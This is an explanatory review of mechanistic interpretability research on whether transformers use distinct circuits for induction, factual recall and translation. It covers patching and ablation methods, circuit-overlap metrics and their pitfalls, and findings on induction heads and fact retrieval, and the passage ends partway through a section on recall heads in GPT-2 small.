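# Whether language models use different circuits for induction, factual recall and translation

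## Circuits and the three tasks

A circuit is a small part of a language model that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. The field that looks for circuits, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out from a model's internal numbers how it arrives at its answers. Researchers have described circuits for many narrow tasks, including induction (continuing a pattern by copying from earlier in the text), factual recall (completing a statement with a fact learned in training) and translation. It is an open question whether these three tasks use three differently built circuits or largely the same machinery. Part of the difficulty is that "differently built" has several meanings, so two circuits can differ in one sense but not in another.

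### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words (one model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing"), and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that much of the later circuit research has adopted. Its central idea is the residual stream, which at each position in the text is the running sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added to it so far. The stream only holds this sum. Every part of the model reads from it and adds its output back, so a part in layer 3 can affect a part in layer 20 directly.

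Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head has two separable jobs. One is to choose where to look: at each position it scores that position and the ones before it, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The other is to copy something from the places it looks at. The output of a head at position i is

h(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_O W_V · x(j)

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j, A(i, j) is the weight that the head gives to position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed in training. A separate pair of matrices determines the weights A. Two heads can therefore look at the same word and carry away different things, one of them the word's identity and the other only its grammatical number.

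An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block makes up the other half of a layer. It contains thousands of units called neurons and works on one position at a time. In the equations in Variengien and Winsor (2023), *Look Before You Leap*, the attention term at position k depends on the stream at every position up to k, while the MLP term depends only on the stream at k. An MLP block can therefore transform what is already in the stream at its own position, but it can't bring in a word from elsewhere in the prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

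Since the parts communicate only through the stream, a researcher can draw the model as a graph, with the heads and MLP blocks (together, the components) as nodes and an edge wherever one component can read another's output. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of this graph that is responsible for a given behaviour. The size of the full graph depends on what counts as a node. Their models have between 234 components (Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Qwen3 4B), but between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes when each node is a single MLP neuron. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, count 80,581 edges in Pythia-410m, a small open model with 24 layers.

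### Patching and ablation

A competent model completes the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris". To find the components that matter, a researcher pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, here "The capital of Italy is". The researcher then uses activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and which requires three runs of the model. In the first run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher stores every component's output, called its activation. In the second, the model processes the corrupted prompt and answers "Rome". In the third, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information that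 distinguishes France from Italy. Researchers usually measure this shift with the logit difference, the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", rescaled to 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run. They repeat the third run for each component of interest.

Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the clean-to-corrupted direction denoising and the reverse noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore "Paris", and noising tests whether the component is necessary to keep "Paris". Suppose two heads each carry "France" to the last position, and either one is enough to produce "Paris". Noising one head changes nothing, because the other still carries "France", while denoising either head restores "Paris". If a later MLP block needs both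 heads, noising either one removes "Paris", and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

The components that a patching experiment can detect depend on the corrupted prompt. Swapping France for Italy in "The capital of France is" picks out components that handle the country. Changing the prompt to "La capitale de la France est" would pick out those that track its language, and changing it to "The currency of France is" would pick out those that determine which attribute the model looks up. A component that only signals "the answer is a city" does not show up in the France–Italy comparison, because it does the same thing in both runs. Some studies add random noise to the vectors of the key word instead of swapping the word. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that noise gave peak effects in the MLP blocks two to five times as high as word swaps did. They recommend swaps, because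 noise may give the model inputs unlike any it normally processes and so disrupt how it usually works.

Ablation, which needs no second prompt, removes a component's contribution and tests what the model then does worse. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts. Suppose a head moves information about "France" to the word "is". Zero ablation deletes everything the head adds there, including what it would add for any country. Mean ablation over prompts about many capitals keeps what the head adds for every country and deletes only the information about which country it is. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning in the model.

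Studies also average over different texts. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, averaged over 1,024 random documents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, averaged over translation prompts with the translation cue removed, so their ablation deletes less. Either kind of ablation can understate a component's role, because other heads sometimes compensate when one is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation recovered about 70% of the loss.

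### One prompt for each task

| Task | Prompt | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | lamp river seven oak chair lamp river seven | oak | the prompt |
| Factual recall | The capital of France is | Paris | the weights |
| Translation | Français: "nuage" - English: " | cloud | both |

The weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, take part in all three tasks. The last column shows where the content of the answer comes from. In the induction prompt the words are random, so nothing in ordinary text would lead a model to expect "oak" after "seven". The weights supply a procedure (find the earlier "seven", copy what followed), and the prompt supplies the word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences for much the same reason, since the rule has to work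 whatever the tokens are. Bayat Makou and colleagues use a longer version, with a five-token prefix, the target, ten unrelated tokens and then the prefix again. The factual prompt identifies only the country and the attribute wanted, so "Paris" has to come from the weights.

Translation mixes induction and factual recall, because the prompt gives a meaning and a target language but the weights must supply the word in that language. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) show that a model handles the meaning and the language separately. They put five worked examples before each word to be translated, then patched the residual stream at the last position from one translation prompt into another. The source prompt was for translating "book" from German into Italian, and the target prompt was for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. When they patched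 anywhere from layer 12 to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the model tended to answer "limone", which is the target prompt's word in the source prompt's output language. Token-by-token copying could not produce such translations because, as Feucht and colleagues point out, a translation often has a different number of tokens from the original. For example, "pommes de terre" becomes "pot" and "atoes".

Researchers use "translation" for quite different prompts. Feucht and colleagues give the model a list of ten foreign words followed by a parallel list of English ones, so the model must also track its position in the list. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) uses whole sentences. In Variengien and Winsor's version, an English passage introduces several people, a French translation of it breaks off after "M.", and the correct answer is a surname. The surname is already in the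 English text, so this task is closer to induction than to translating "nuage" into English, at least in where the answer comes from.

The corrupted prompts also differ across tasks. For induction, Bayat Makou and colleagues replace the repeated prefix with random tokens, which leaves no pattern to continue. For translation, Zhang and colleagues replace the name of the target language with "Nothing", which removes the request to translate. The France–Italy swap keeps the task and changes only the answer. Removing the task should reveal the components that detect it, which changing only the answer can miss. This alone may explain some of the difference between two published circuits.

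### What "structurally distinct" can mean

Two circuits may use different heads and MLP blocks. They may share components but connect them differently, so that the same head passes its output to different components in each task. They may differ in the proportion of heads to MLP blocks and in the depth at which these sit. Or they may carry out different algorithms, meaning different sequences of steps from prompt to answer.

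Two circuits can use the same algorithm without sharing any components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". A second circuit in the same model could complete "Golden Gate" with "Bridge" using a different first-layer head and a different second-layer neuron. The two circuits would have no components or connections in common, so an overlap score computed on components would be zero. But both would consist of one head followed by one neuron at the same depths, and a description of their steps would be the same.

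Real models show similar mismatches between a circuit's connections and its algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the copying task fixed and varied only how common the words were, extracting 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The connections differed between common and rare words. But the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model, and the researchers conclude that the circuits do the same computation.

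Conversely, the same heads can influence each other differently when the task changes, which a count of shared components would miss. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models a few facts about which arrows connect points A, B and C, then asked either whether a path runs from A to C through B or whether a direct arrow joins A to C. They followed the same heads under both questions. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question more than doubled the earliest head's influence on the third head and nearly eliminated its influence on the second.

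*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks: working out which of two people receives a gift, and naming the colour of one of several objects. The circuits share 25 of 32 attention heads (about 78%), and both end with heads that copy a word from the prompt. They differ in the heads that control which word is copied. In the gift task, a group of heads marks the name to ignore, while in the colour task a different group points to the object to pick. Whether this is one algorithm with a variation or two algorithms depends on how finely one describes the steps.

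Makeup is the easiest of the four to measure, but perhaps the least informative by itself. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks are about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. If MLP blocks are a large share of most circuits, two circuits can have a similar makeup for reasons that have little to do with either task.

### Three hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the three tasks use separate circuits. Feucht and colleagues proposed this for two kinds of copying. In their account, token induction heads copy one token at a time and are used for verbatim repetition, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, whatever its language, and are used for translation. The two kinds of head work in parallel and independently. Their proposal does not cover factual recall. Extending it to all three tasks would mean adding a third circuit that retrieves the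 answer from the model's weights, and expecting little overlap among the three.

Another view is that models have a stock of general parts and add a few specific ones for each task. Merullo and colleagues base this view on the two tasks they studied, and suggest that a fairly small number of task-general building blocks might explain much of what a model does. In Li and Subramani's study of Llama-3.2-3B, the components shared across task circuits are mostly MLP blocks, along with a few general-purpose heads. On this view, induction, recall and translation would share most of their components, and only a small part of each circuit would be specific to its task.

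The remaining hypothesis is that a single retrieval procedure handles all three tasks and only the content changes. Variengien and Winsor divide a retrieval task into a request (what the prompt asks for) and a context (the material that holds the answer). They argue that middle layers at the last position process the request and later layers then fetch the matching item. For "lamp river seven", the request would be for whatever followed "seven" before. For the capital of France, it would be for an attribute of a country, and the model's stored knowledge would take the place of the context. Under this hypothesis, different components could carry out the same algorithm. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found heads that help retrieve a city's name only when it is one particular name, such as Cusco. Two tasks could therefore follow the same procedure with few heads in common, in which case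 their circuits would differ in components but not in algorithm.

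## How the likeness of two circuits is measured

Researchers have to extract two circuits from the model before they can compare them. Some of the choices they make during extraction change how alike the circuits look.

### Extracting a circuit

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, already has 32,491 edges, so most studies now estimate the effect of patching an edge instead of measuring it. The basic method is edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested against slower methods. It takes one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass, the calculation that training also uses to work out how the output would respond to small changes inside the model. The score of an edge from component u to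 component v is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, m is the metric (often the logit difference), and ∇ᵥm is the gradient, the rate at which m changes as v's input changes. The score is therefore the change in u's output multiplied by the sensitivity of the answer to that change. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges. The researcher averages each edge's score over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. Taking absolute values keeps the edges that push against the right answer, which are also part of how the model behaves.

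EAP assumes that the metric changes linearly as an activation moves from its clean value to its corrupted value, which is often wrong. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP scores and actual patching effects (R² = 0.27). EAP misses an edge's effect completely when the gradient at the clean activation is zero. For example, suppose the logit difference rises from 0 to 4 as an edge's activation goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 4. If the activation is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching the edge lowers the logit difference by 4, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because the gradient at 1 is zero.

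Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with a version that uses integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It averages the gradient over n blends of the two prompts:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/n) Σₖ ∇ᵥm(s′ + (k/n)(s − s′)), for k = 1 to n

Here s and s′ are the starting vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. They used n = 5. If the activation in the example changes linearly with the blend, the gradient is 8 at the first two blends and 0 at the other three. The average is 3.2, so the score is −3.2, much closer to the true effect of −4. This difference in accuracy can determine whether a circuit works at all. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small ("The keys on the cabinet" → "are"), EAP's circuits failed entirely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP had missed a crucial edge that EAP-IG found, from the input to the first MLP block.

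The scores only rank the edges, so the researcher still has to choose a cut-off. One option is to fix the circuit's size. Li and Subramani take the top 10% of components for each prompt (they also tried values from 1% to 30%) and keep those that recur in at least half the prompts. The other option is to fix the share of the model's performance that the circuit must recover. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovers 85%. A fixed size can leave out part of one task's circuit and include irrelevant parts in another's. A fixed performance level avoids this but gives circuits of different sizes, which in Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle's study ranged from 0.71% of the model's edges for subject–verb agreement to 3.00% for naming an object's colour.

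### Faithfulness

The 85% is a value of normalised faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

where m is the full model's score on the clean prompts, m_0 is its score on the corrupted prompts, and m_C is its score when it processes the clean prompts but every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. F is 0 if the circuit does no better than the corrupted model and 1 if it matches the full model. A value below 1 implies that the circuit lacks edges that help with the task. A value above 1 suggests that it lacks edges that work against the task, so that it does better than the model it is supposed to explain.

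*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for sentences with ambiguous openings, with values from 0.07 to 3.48. The circuit at 0.07 is probably missing many necessary parts, and the one at 3.48 probably omits many parts that favour the wrong reading. A value near 1 can also be misleading, because the two kinds of omission can cancel out.

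The same F can mean different things on different tasks. In Hanna and colleagues' 2024 figures, when GPT-2 small has to name a country's capital, its average logit difference is 6.78 on clean prompts and −6.86 on corrupted ones, which name another country. A circuit with a logit difference of 4.73 then has an F of 0.85, although it has only 70% of the full model's preference for the right capital. A circuit with no preference between the two capitals would still score 0.50. On the gift task, where the corrupted prompt removes the clue to the answer, the two averages are 3.80 and 0.03, so an F of 0.85 means about 85% of the preference, and a circuit with no preference scores about zero. Induction prompts with a randomised prefix are more like the gift task, and the France–Italy swap is like the capitals task, so an 85% cut-off is probably more lenient for factual recall than for induction.

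Measuring F at many circuit sizes avoids relying on a single cut-off. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does this with two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of F against circuit size, so it is high when small circuits perform well. The circuit–model distance is the area between that curve and the line F = 1, so it is low when circuits behave like the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the distance for explaining the model's whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the distance penalises methods for correctly finding components with negative effects, because including those components lowers F. Both scores rate methods for extracting circuits and do not compare the circuits of two tasks.

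### Measures of likeness

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union (IoU), or Jaccard index | parts in both circuits ÷ parts in either | whether two tasks use the same components, or the same connections if the parts are edges |
| Recall | parts in both circuits ÷ parts in one of them | whether one circuit contains the other |
| Cross-task faithfulness | F of one task's circuit on the other task | whether one circuit is enough for both tasks |
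| Specificity gap | a task's loss of accuracy without its own circuit − its average loss without other tasks' circuits | whether a task depends on its own circuit more than on others |
| Double dissociation | remove each circuit in turn and test both tasks | whether each task can do without the other's circuit |

IoU is the most common measure and the most sensitive to size. If a 50-head circuit lies wholly inside a 200-head circuit, their IoU is only 0.25, the smaller size divided by the larger. Recall shows that the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one's heads, which make up a quarter of its own. But a large circuit also has high recall by chance. In a model with 1,000 heads, 200 heads picked at random would include about 20% of any other circuit.

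IoU and recall also count a vital edge and a marginal one equally. Weighting each edge by its score would in principle be better, but Hanna and colleagues tried this in pilot experiments for their 2025 study and got very similar values for all pairs of circuits. This is probably because EAP and EAP-IG rank edges better than they estimate the size of each edge's effect.

Cross-task faithfulness reflects the importance of edges indirectly, since a circuit that lacks a vital edge will do badly. The score also depends on which circuit is tested on which task. In their 2024 study, Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming a thing's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"). The circuits had a component IoU of 0.58. The category circuit reached an F of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The category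 circuit was much larger, and a large circuit is more likely to include what another task needs. A circuit can also score well on a second task because it leaves out the parts that work against that task.

The remaining two measures come from removing circuits instead of running them alone. Li and Subramani write Δ_A^B for the accuracy that task A loses when they ablate task B's circuit. The specificity gap of task A is

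gap(A) = Δ_A^A − average of Δ_A^B over all other tasks B

Suppose factual recall loses 60 points of accuracy without its own circuit, 50 without the induction circuit and 10 without the translation circuit. The gap between the first loss and the average of the other two is 30 points, which suggests a fairly specific circuit. But averaging hides how much the two losses differ, and removing the induction circuit hurts recall almost as much as removing its own. The gap also shrinks if the other circuits are larger, because removing more of the model hurts every task more. If accuracy falls to zero whichever circuit is removed, the gap is zero whatever the circuits contain.

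Recall and induction show a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology, if removing the recall circuit harms recall but not induction, and removing the induction circuit harms induction but not recall. The first result alone is weak evidence because recall may simply be the more fragile task, which the second result rules out. Li and Subramani don't use the term, but a table of Δ values for every pair of tasks is enough to look for one. Unequal circuit sizes are a problem here too, so each removal needs a control. Li and Subramani use a random set from outside the circuit with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. They also ablate the parts that two circuits share separately from the parts unique to each, because a few shared parts could otherwise prevent a dissociation between circuits that are mostly separate.

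None of these measures directly tests whether two circuits use the same algorithm. The toy circuits for "Nobel Peace" and "Golden Gate" would show a perfect double dissociation, even though they follow the same steps. Comparing makeup only involves counting the heads and MLP blocks in each layer.

### Overlap and chance

Take a model with 1,000 attention heads and two circuits of 50 heads each that share 10. Their union has 90 heads, so the IoU is 10/90 = 0.11. This looks low, but two random sets of 50 heads would share 2.5 heads on average, for an IoU of about 0.03. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability that they share exactly k heads:

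P(k) = C(50, k) · C(950, 50 − k) / C(1000, 50)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up the terms from k = 10 upwards gives about 1 in 11,000. The two circuits therefore have far more in common than chance predicts, even though 80% of each is absent from the other.

If the model also has 32 MLP blocks and both circuits include all of them, the circuits share 42 components out of 122. The IoU rises to 0.34, even though nothing specific to either task has changed. This assumption is realistic, as Hanna and colleagues' 2025 study found every MLP block in every task's circuit.

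The usual chance test doesn't correct for this. If all 1,032 components are equally likely to be picked, two random sets of 82 have an IoU of about 0.04, so 0.34 looks even further above chance than 0.11 did. A fairer baseline includes the 32 MLP blocks in both random sets and draws only the heads at random. This gives an IoU of about 0.27, not far below 0.34. Comparisons between induction, recall and translation are therefore safer if they report heads and MLP blocks separately, or use random sets with the same number of each component type as the circuits.

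Chance overlap also depends on the unit. The circuits in the 2025 study took up around 25% of the model when the units were components, but only a few per cent when they were edges, because including a component means including all its outgoing edges. Two random sets of 25% of the units have an IoU of 0.14, while two random sets of 1% have an IoU of 0.005. An IoU of 0.15 is therefore close to chance for circuits that take up 25% of the model, but thirty times chance for circuits that take up 1%.

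### Whether a task has only one circuit

All these measures depend on each task having a definite circuit to compare. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested part of this assumption on the published GPT-2 circuit for the gift task. The original study reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and changed how they tested it. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially, in one version to a median well over 100%. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average, and also when they ablated at every position in the text. They found similar results for two other circuits, one of them for facts about sports players. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used the same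 procedure.

The result also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging over prompts. If the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 1, averaging the logit differences first gives 1.5/2.25, or 67%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, where the percentages varied widely and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands.

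Miller and colleagues then turned to tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from a known algorithm, so that there is a right answer to check against. One of these models calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the edge. Swapping in activations from another prompt preserves it, so the circuit can leave the edge out. Three extraction methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers defined the right answer with the same kind of ablation that the methods used. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not determine the best circuit, because the ablation is part of the definition of the task. Two circuits found with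 different ablations are therefore circuits for different tasks, and their overlap is hard to interpret.

A more basic worry is that several circuits may pass the same test equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each of the 85 had more than 500 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (circuits together with their interpretations) rose from 38 to 910,000.

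It's unclear how far this applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks had no attention heads and learned trivial tasks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why. Their networks had fewer valid explanations when they had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates, so the problem may be smaller in language models, which have to learn a great many tasks.

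In larger models nobody can check every circuit, but researchers can repeat an extraction and see whether the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Part of the variation they found comes from the model itself. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With EAP, it often varied by more than its average size. They then drew 100 random resamples of the same prompts, with some repeated and others left out, and used EAP-IG to extract a circuit from each. The edges of these circuits had an average IoU of 0.56, compared with about 0.8 when the prompts were newly generated or paraphrased.

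Changing the settings had larger effects. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to give a year later than a stated one, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges (an IoU of 0.086). Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. Such similar disagreement rates despite little overlap would be expected if the task has several adequate circuits. The same study's gift-task circuits were also unstable, but they are weaker evidence because they matched the model poorly, disagreeing with it on at least 69% of prompts.

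Whether an overlap counts as low depends on these figures. An IoU of 0.5 between the recall and translation circuits would be good evidence that they differ if repeated extractions of the recall circuit had an IoU of 0.95 with each other, but almost no evidence if that figure were 0.56. A study that compares tasks therefore needs the overlap between repeated extractions for each task as a ceiling, and the chance overlap as a floor. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average IoU of at least 0.8 under resampling to be called stable.

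Some defenders of circuit analysis, including Hanna and colleagues in their 2024 paper, accept that many circuits can reach a given faithfulness, but argue that a circuit which is also complete, with no relevant part missing, "should be relatively unique". This is plausible, but they concede that completeness is hard to test. Other defenders reply that an explanation that lets researchers predict and control a model is useful even if it has rivals. That may be enough for someone who wants to edit a model, but it is less help in deciding whether induction, recall and translation use different circuits, since the answer could depend on which of the rival circuits researchers happened to extract.

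A more promising reply is that the instability may mostly affect unimportant parts of a circuit. Méloux and colleagues count all edges equally, and they allow that a circuit might have a stable core and a changing periphery. Bayat Makou and colleagues' Pythia copying circuits fit this description because they share a core of connections. Larger units also seem more stable. Using EAP-IG, Li and Subramani found that components that appear in the circuits for at least half the prompts make up a median of 88.6% of the circuit for any one prompt, compared with 3.9% for single neurons. But even with components, they got quite different circuits for the same task when they switched attribution methods.

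## Studies of one task at a time

Researchers have mostly studied induction, factual recall and translation separately and in different models, so the heads and MLP blocks they report cannot be matched directly. But most of the studies also describe the steps from prompt to answer, and these can be compared.

### Induction

To continue the sequence "lamp river seven oak chair lamp river seven", a model has to predict "oak", the word that followed the earlier "seven". A single attention head can't do this from the starting vectors. A head's attention depends on comparing the vector at its own position with the vectors at earlier positions, and the starting vector for "oak" doesn't indicate that "seven" came before it. Elhage and colleagues found that in small two-layer transformers without MLP blocks, two heads, one in each layer, do this together.

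The head in the first layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it copies the identity of the previous word into the stream. The stream at "oak" then contains the identities of both the current word, "oak", and the word before it, "seven".

The head in the second layer is the induction head, which first has to find a match. At the final "seven", which is position 8, it gives each position j the score

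score(8, j) = x(8)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x(j)

where x is the residual stream and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that determine where the head looks. In an induction head, these matrices compare the current word at position 8 with the preceding word recorded at position j. The score is high at "oak", where the preceding word was "seven". It is low at the earlier "seven" itself, where the preceding word was "river".

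The head then copies "oak" by multiplying the stream at that position by W_O W_V, which picks out the word and raises its logit. Matching and copying use different matrices, so a model could in principle combine the same match with a different output. For example, a head that found "oak" the same way but wrote "chêne" would be translating it into French. Feucht and colleagues' concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning, come close to this.

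Elhage and colleagues looked for both matching and copying in the model's weights. A matrix that does either should map each token mostly to itself, and such matrices tend to have positive eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged). The induction heads in their model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both operations. These heads also continued repeated sequences of random tokens.

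Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers to find how much of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, comes from induction heads. They rate the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLP blocks, but as medium and correlational for large models. They also suggest that similar heads carry out a looser version of the induction algorithm, in which the current word only has to resemble an earlier one, not match it.

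Models also differ in which token their retrieval heads attend to. These heads find the parts of a long text that help to answer a question. *HeadMem* (2026) reports that, on repeated random tokens, retrieval heads in a Llama model had an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the model's other heads. When a word in the question also appeared in the text, the Llama retrieval heads put 8.99% of their attention on the token just after it, compared with 0.38% for other heads. The retrieval heads in Qwen2.5 instead put 7.01% on the matching word itself. Both models rely on these heads, since masking 16 of them lowered scores on a long-text test from 82.5 to 54.4 in Llama and from 71.5 to 44.1 in Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 may still have ordinary induction heads, because the researchers selected heads that help to answer questions, not heads that continue sequences. Still, a mechanism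 found in one family of models may not work the same way in another.

### Factual recall

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL retrieves the answer to prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject's name with random noise. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

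At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy them to the last position.

They tested the idea by editing a single MLP block. They treated its second weight matrix W as a table that returns a stored value v when it receives a key k, and changed one entry:

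Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here k is the key, the vector that represents "Space Needle" inside the block, and C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The vector v is chosen to make the model answer "Paris", and Λ is proportional to v − Wk, the gap between this desired output and the current one. The new matrix gives Ŵk = v, and the formula keeps the effect on other stored facts small. After edits of this kind, GPT-2 XL gave the inserted answer to 99.8% of a set of test questions.

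This shows that a middle MLP block can determine the answer, but not that the block originally held the fact, since a strong enough signal there might override a fact stored elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between locating facts by causal tracing and editing them. It also notes that causal tracing in practice restores several adjacent layers at once, such as five or ten, so the method identifies a range of layers rather than a single block. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise exaggerates the role of MLP blocks compared with swapping words.

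Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the fact gets to the end of the prompt in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly and about as many for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then stopped the last position from attending to selected words over several adjacent layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%. The relation words had their main effect in earlier layers than the subject did, whichever came first in the sentence.

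From this and further experiments, Geva and colleagues describe three steps. Applied to "The capital of France is", they are:

1. **Enrichment.** Early MLP blocks add many facts about France to the stream at "France".
2. **Passing on the relation.** Attention carries the information that the prompt asks for a capital to the last position.
3. **Extraction.** Heads in the upper layers look back from the last position to "France" and pick out "Paris".

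To measure enrichment, the researchers converted the stream at the subject's last token into scores for every word in the vocabulary. They counted how many of the top 50 words, excluding common ones, appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related words approached 50% in the later layers. For the average of the subject's starting vectors, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. The share depended mainly on the early MLP blocks.

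Geva and colleagues observed attention heads extracting the attribute in about 70% of predictions. The heads' own matrices often contained mappings from subjects to attributes, so the heads did more than move an answer that an MLP block had already found. Geva and colleagues therefore give attention heads a larger part in recall than Meng and colleagues did, and they place the important MLP blocks in earlier layers. Both studies found that a great deal of processing happens at the subject's last token, before the model reaches the end of the prompt.

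Extraction resembles the copying step in induction. In both, a head at the last position attends to an earlier position and writes something that raises the logit of the right answer. In induction that answer, "oak", is already in the prompt, but in factual recall "Paris" has to come from the early MLP blocks or from the head's own matrices. The factual prompt also contains no repeated word to match, so extraction heads need a different way to select the earlier position.

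### A country head and a general head

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, place the lookup later still in a smaller model, GPT-2 small. They gave it 225 prompts about capitals, made from 15 countries and 15 sentence templates. The two heads with the largest positive effect on the answer were L9H8 (head 8 in layer 9) and L10H0 (head 0 in layer 10). Both attend mainly to the country and move its name to the last position. The more they attended to the country, the more strongly they wrote its name there (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90).

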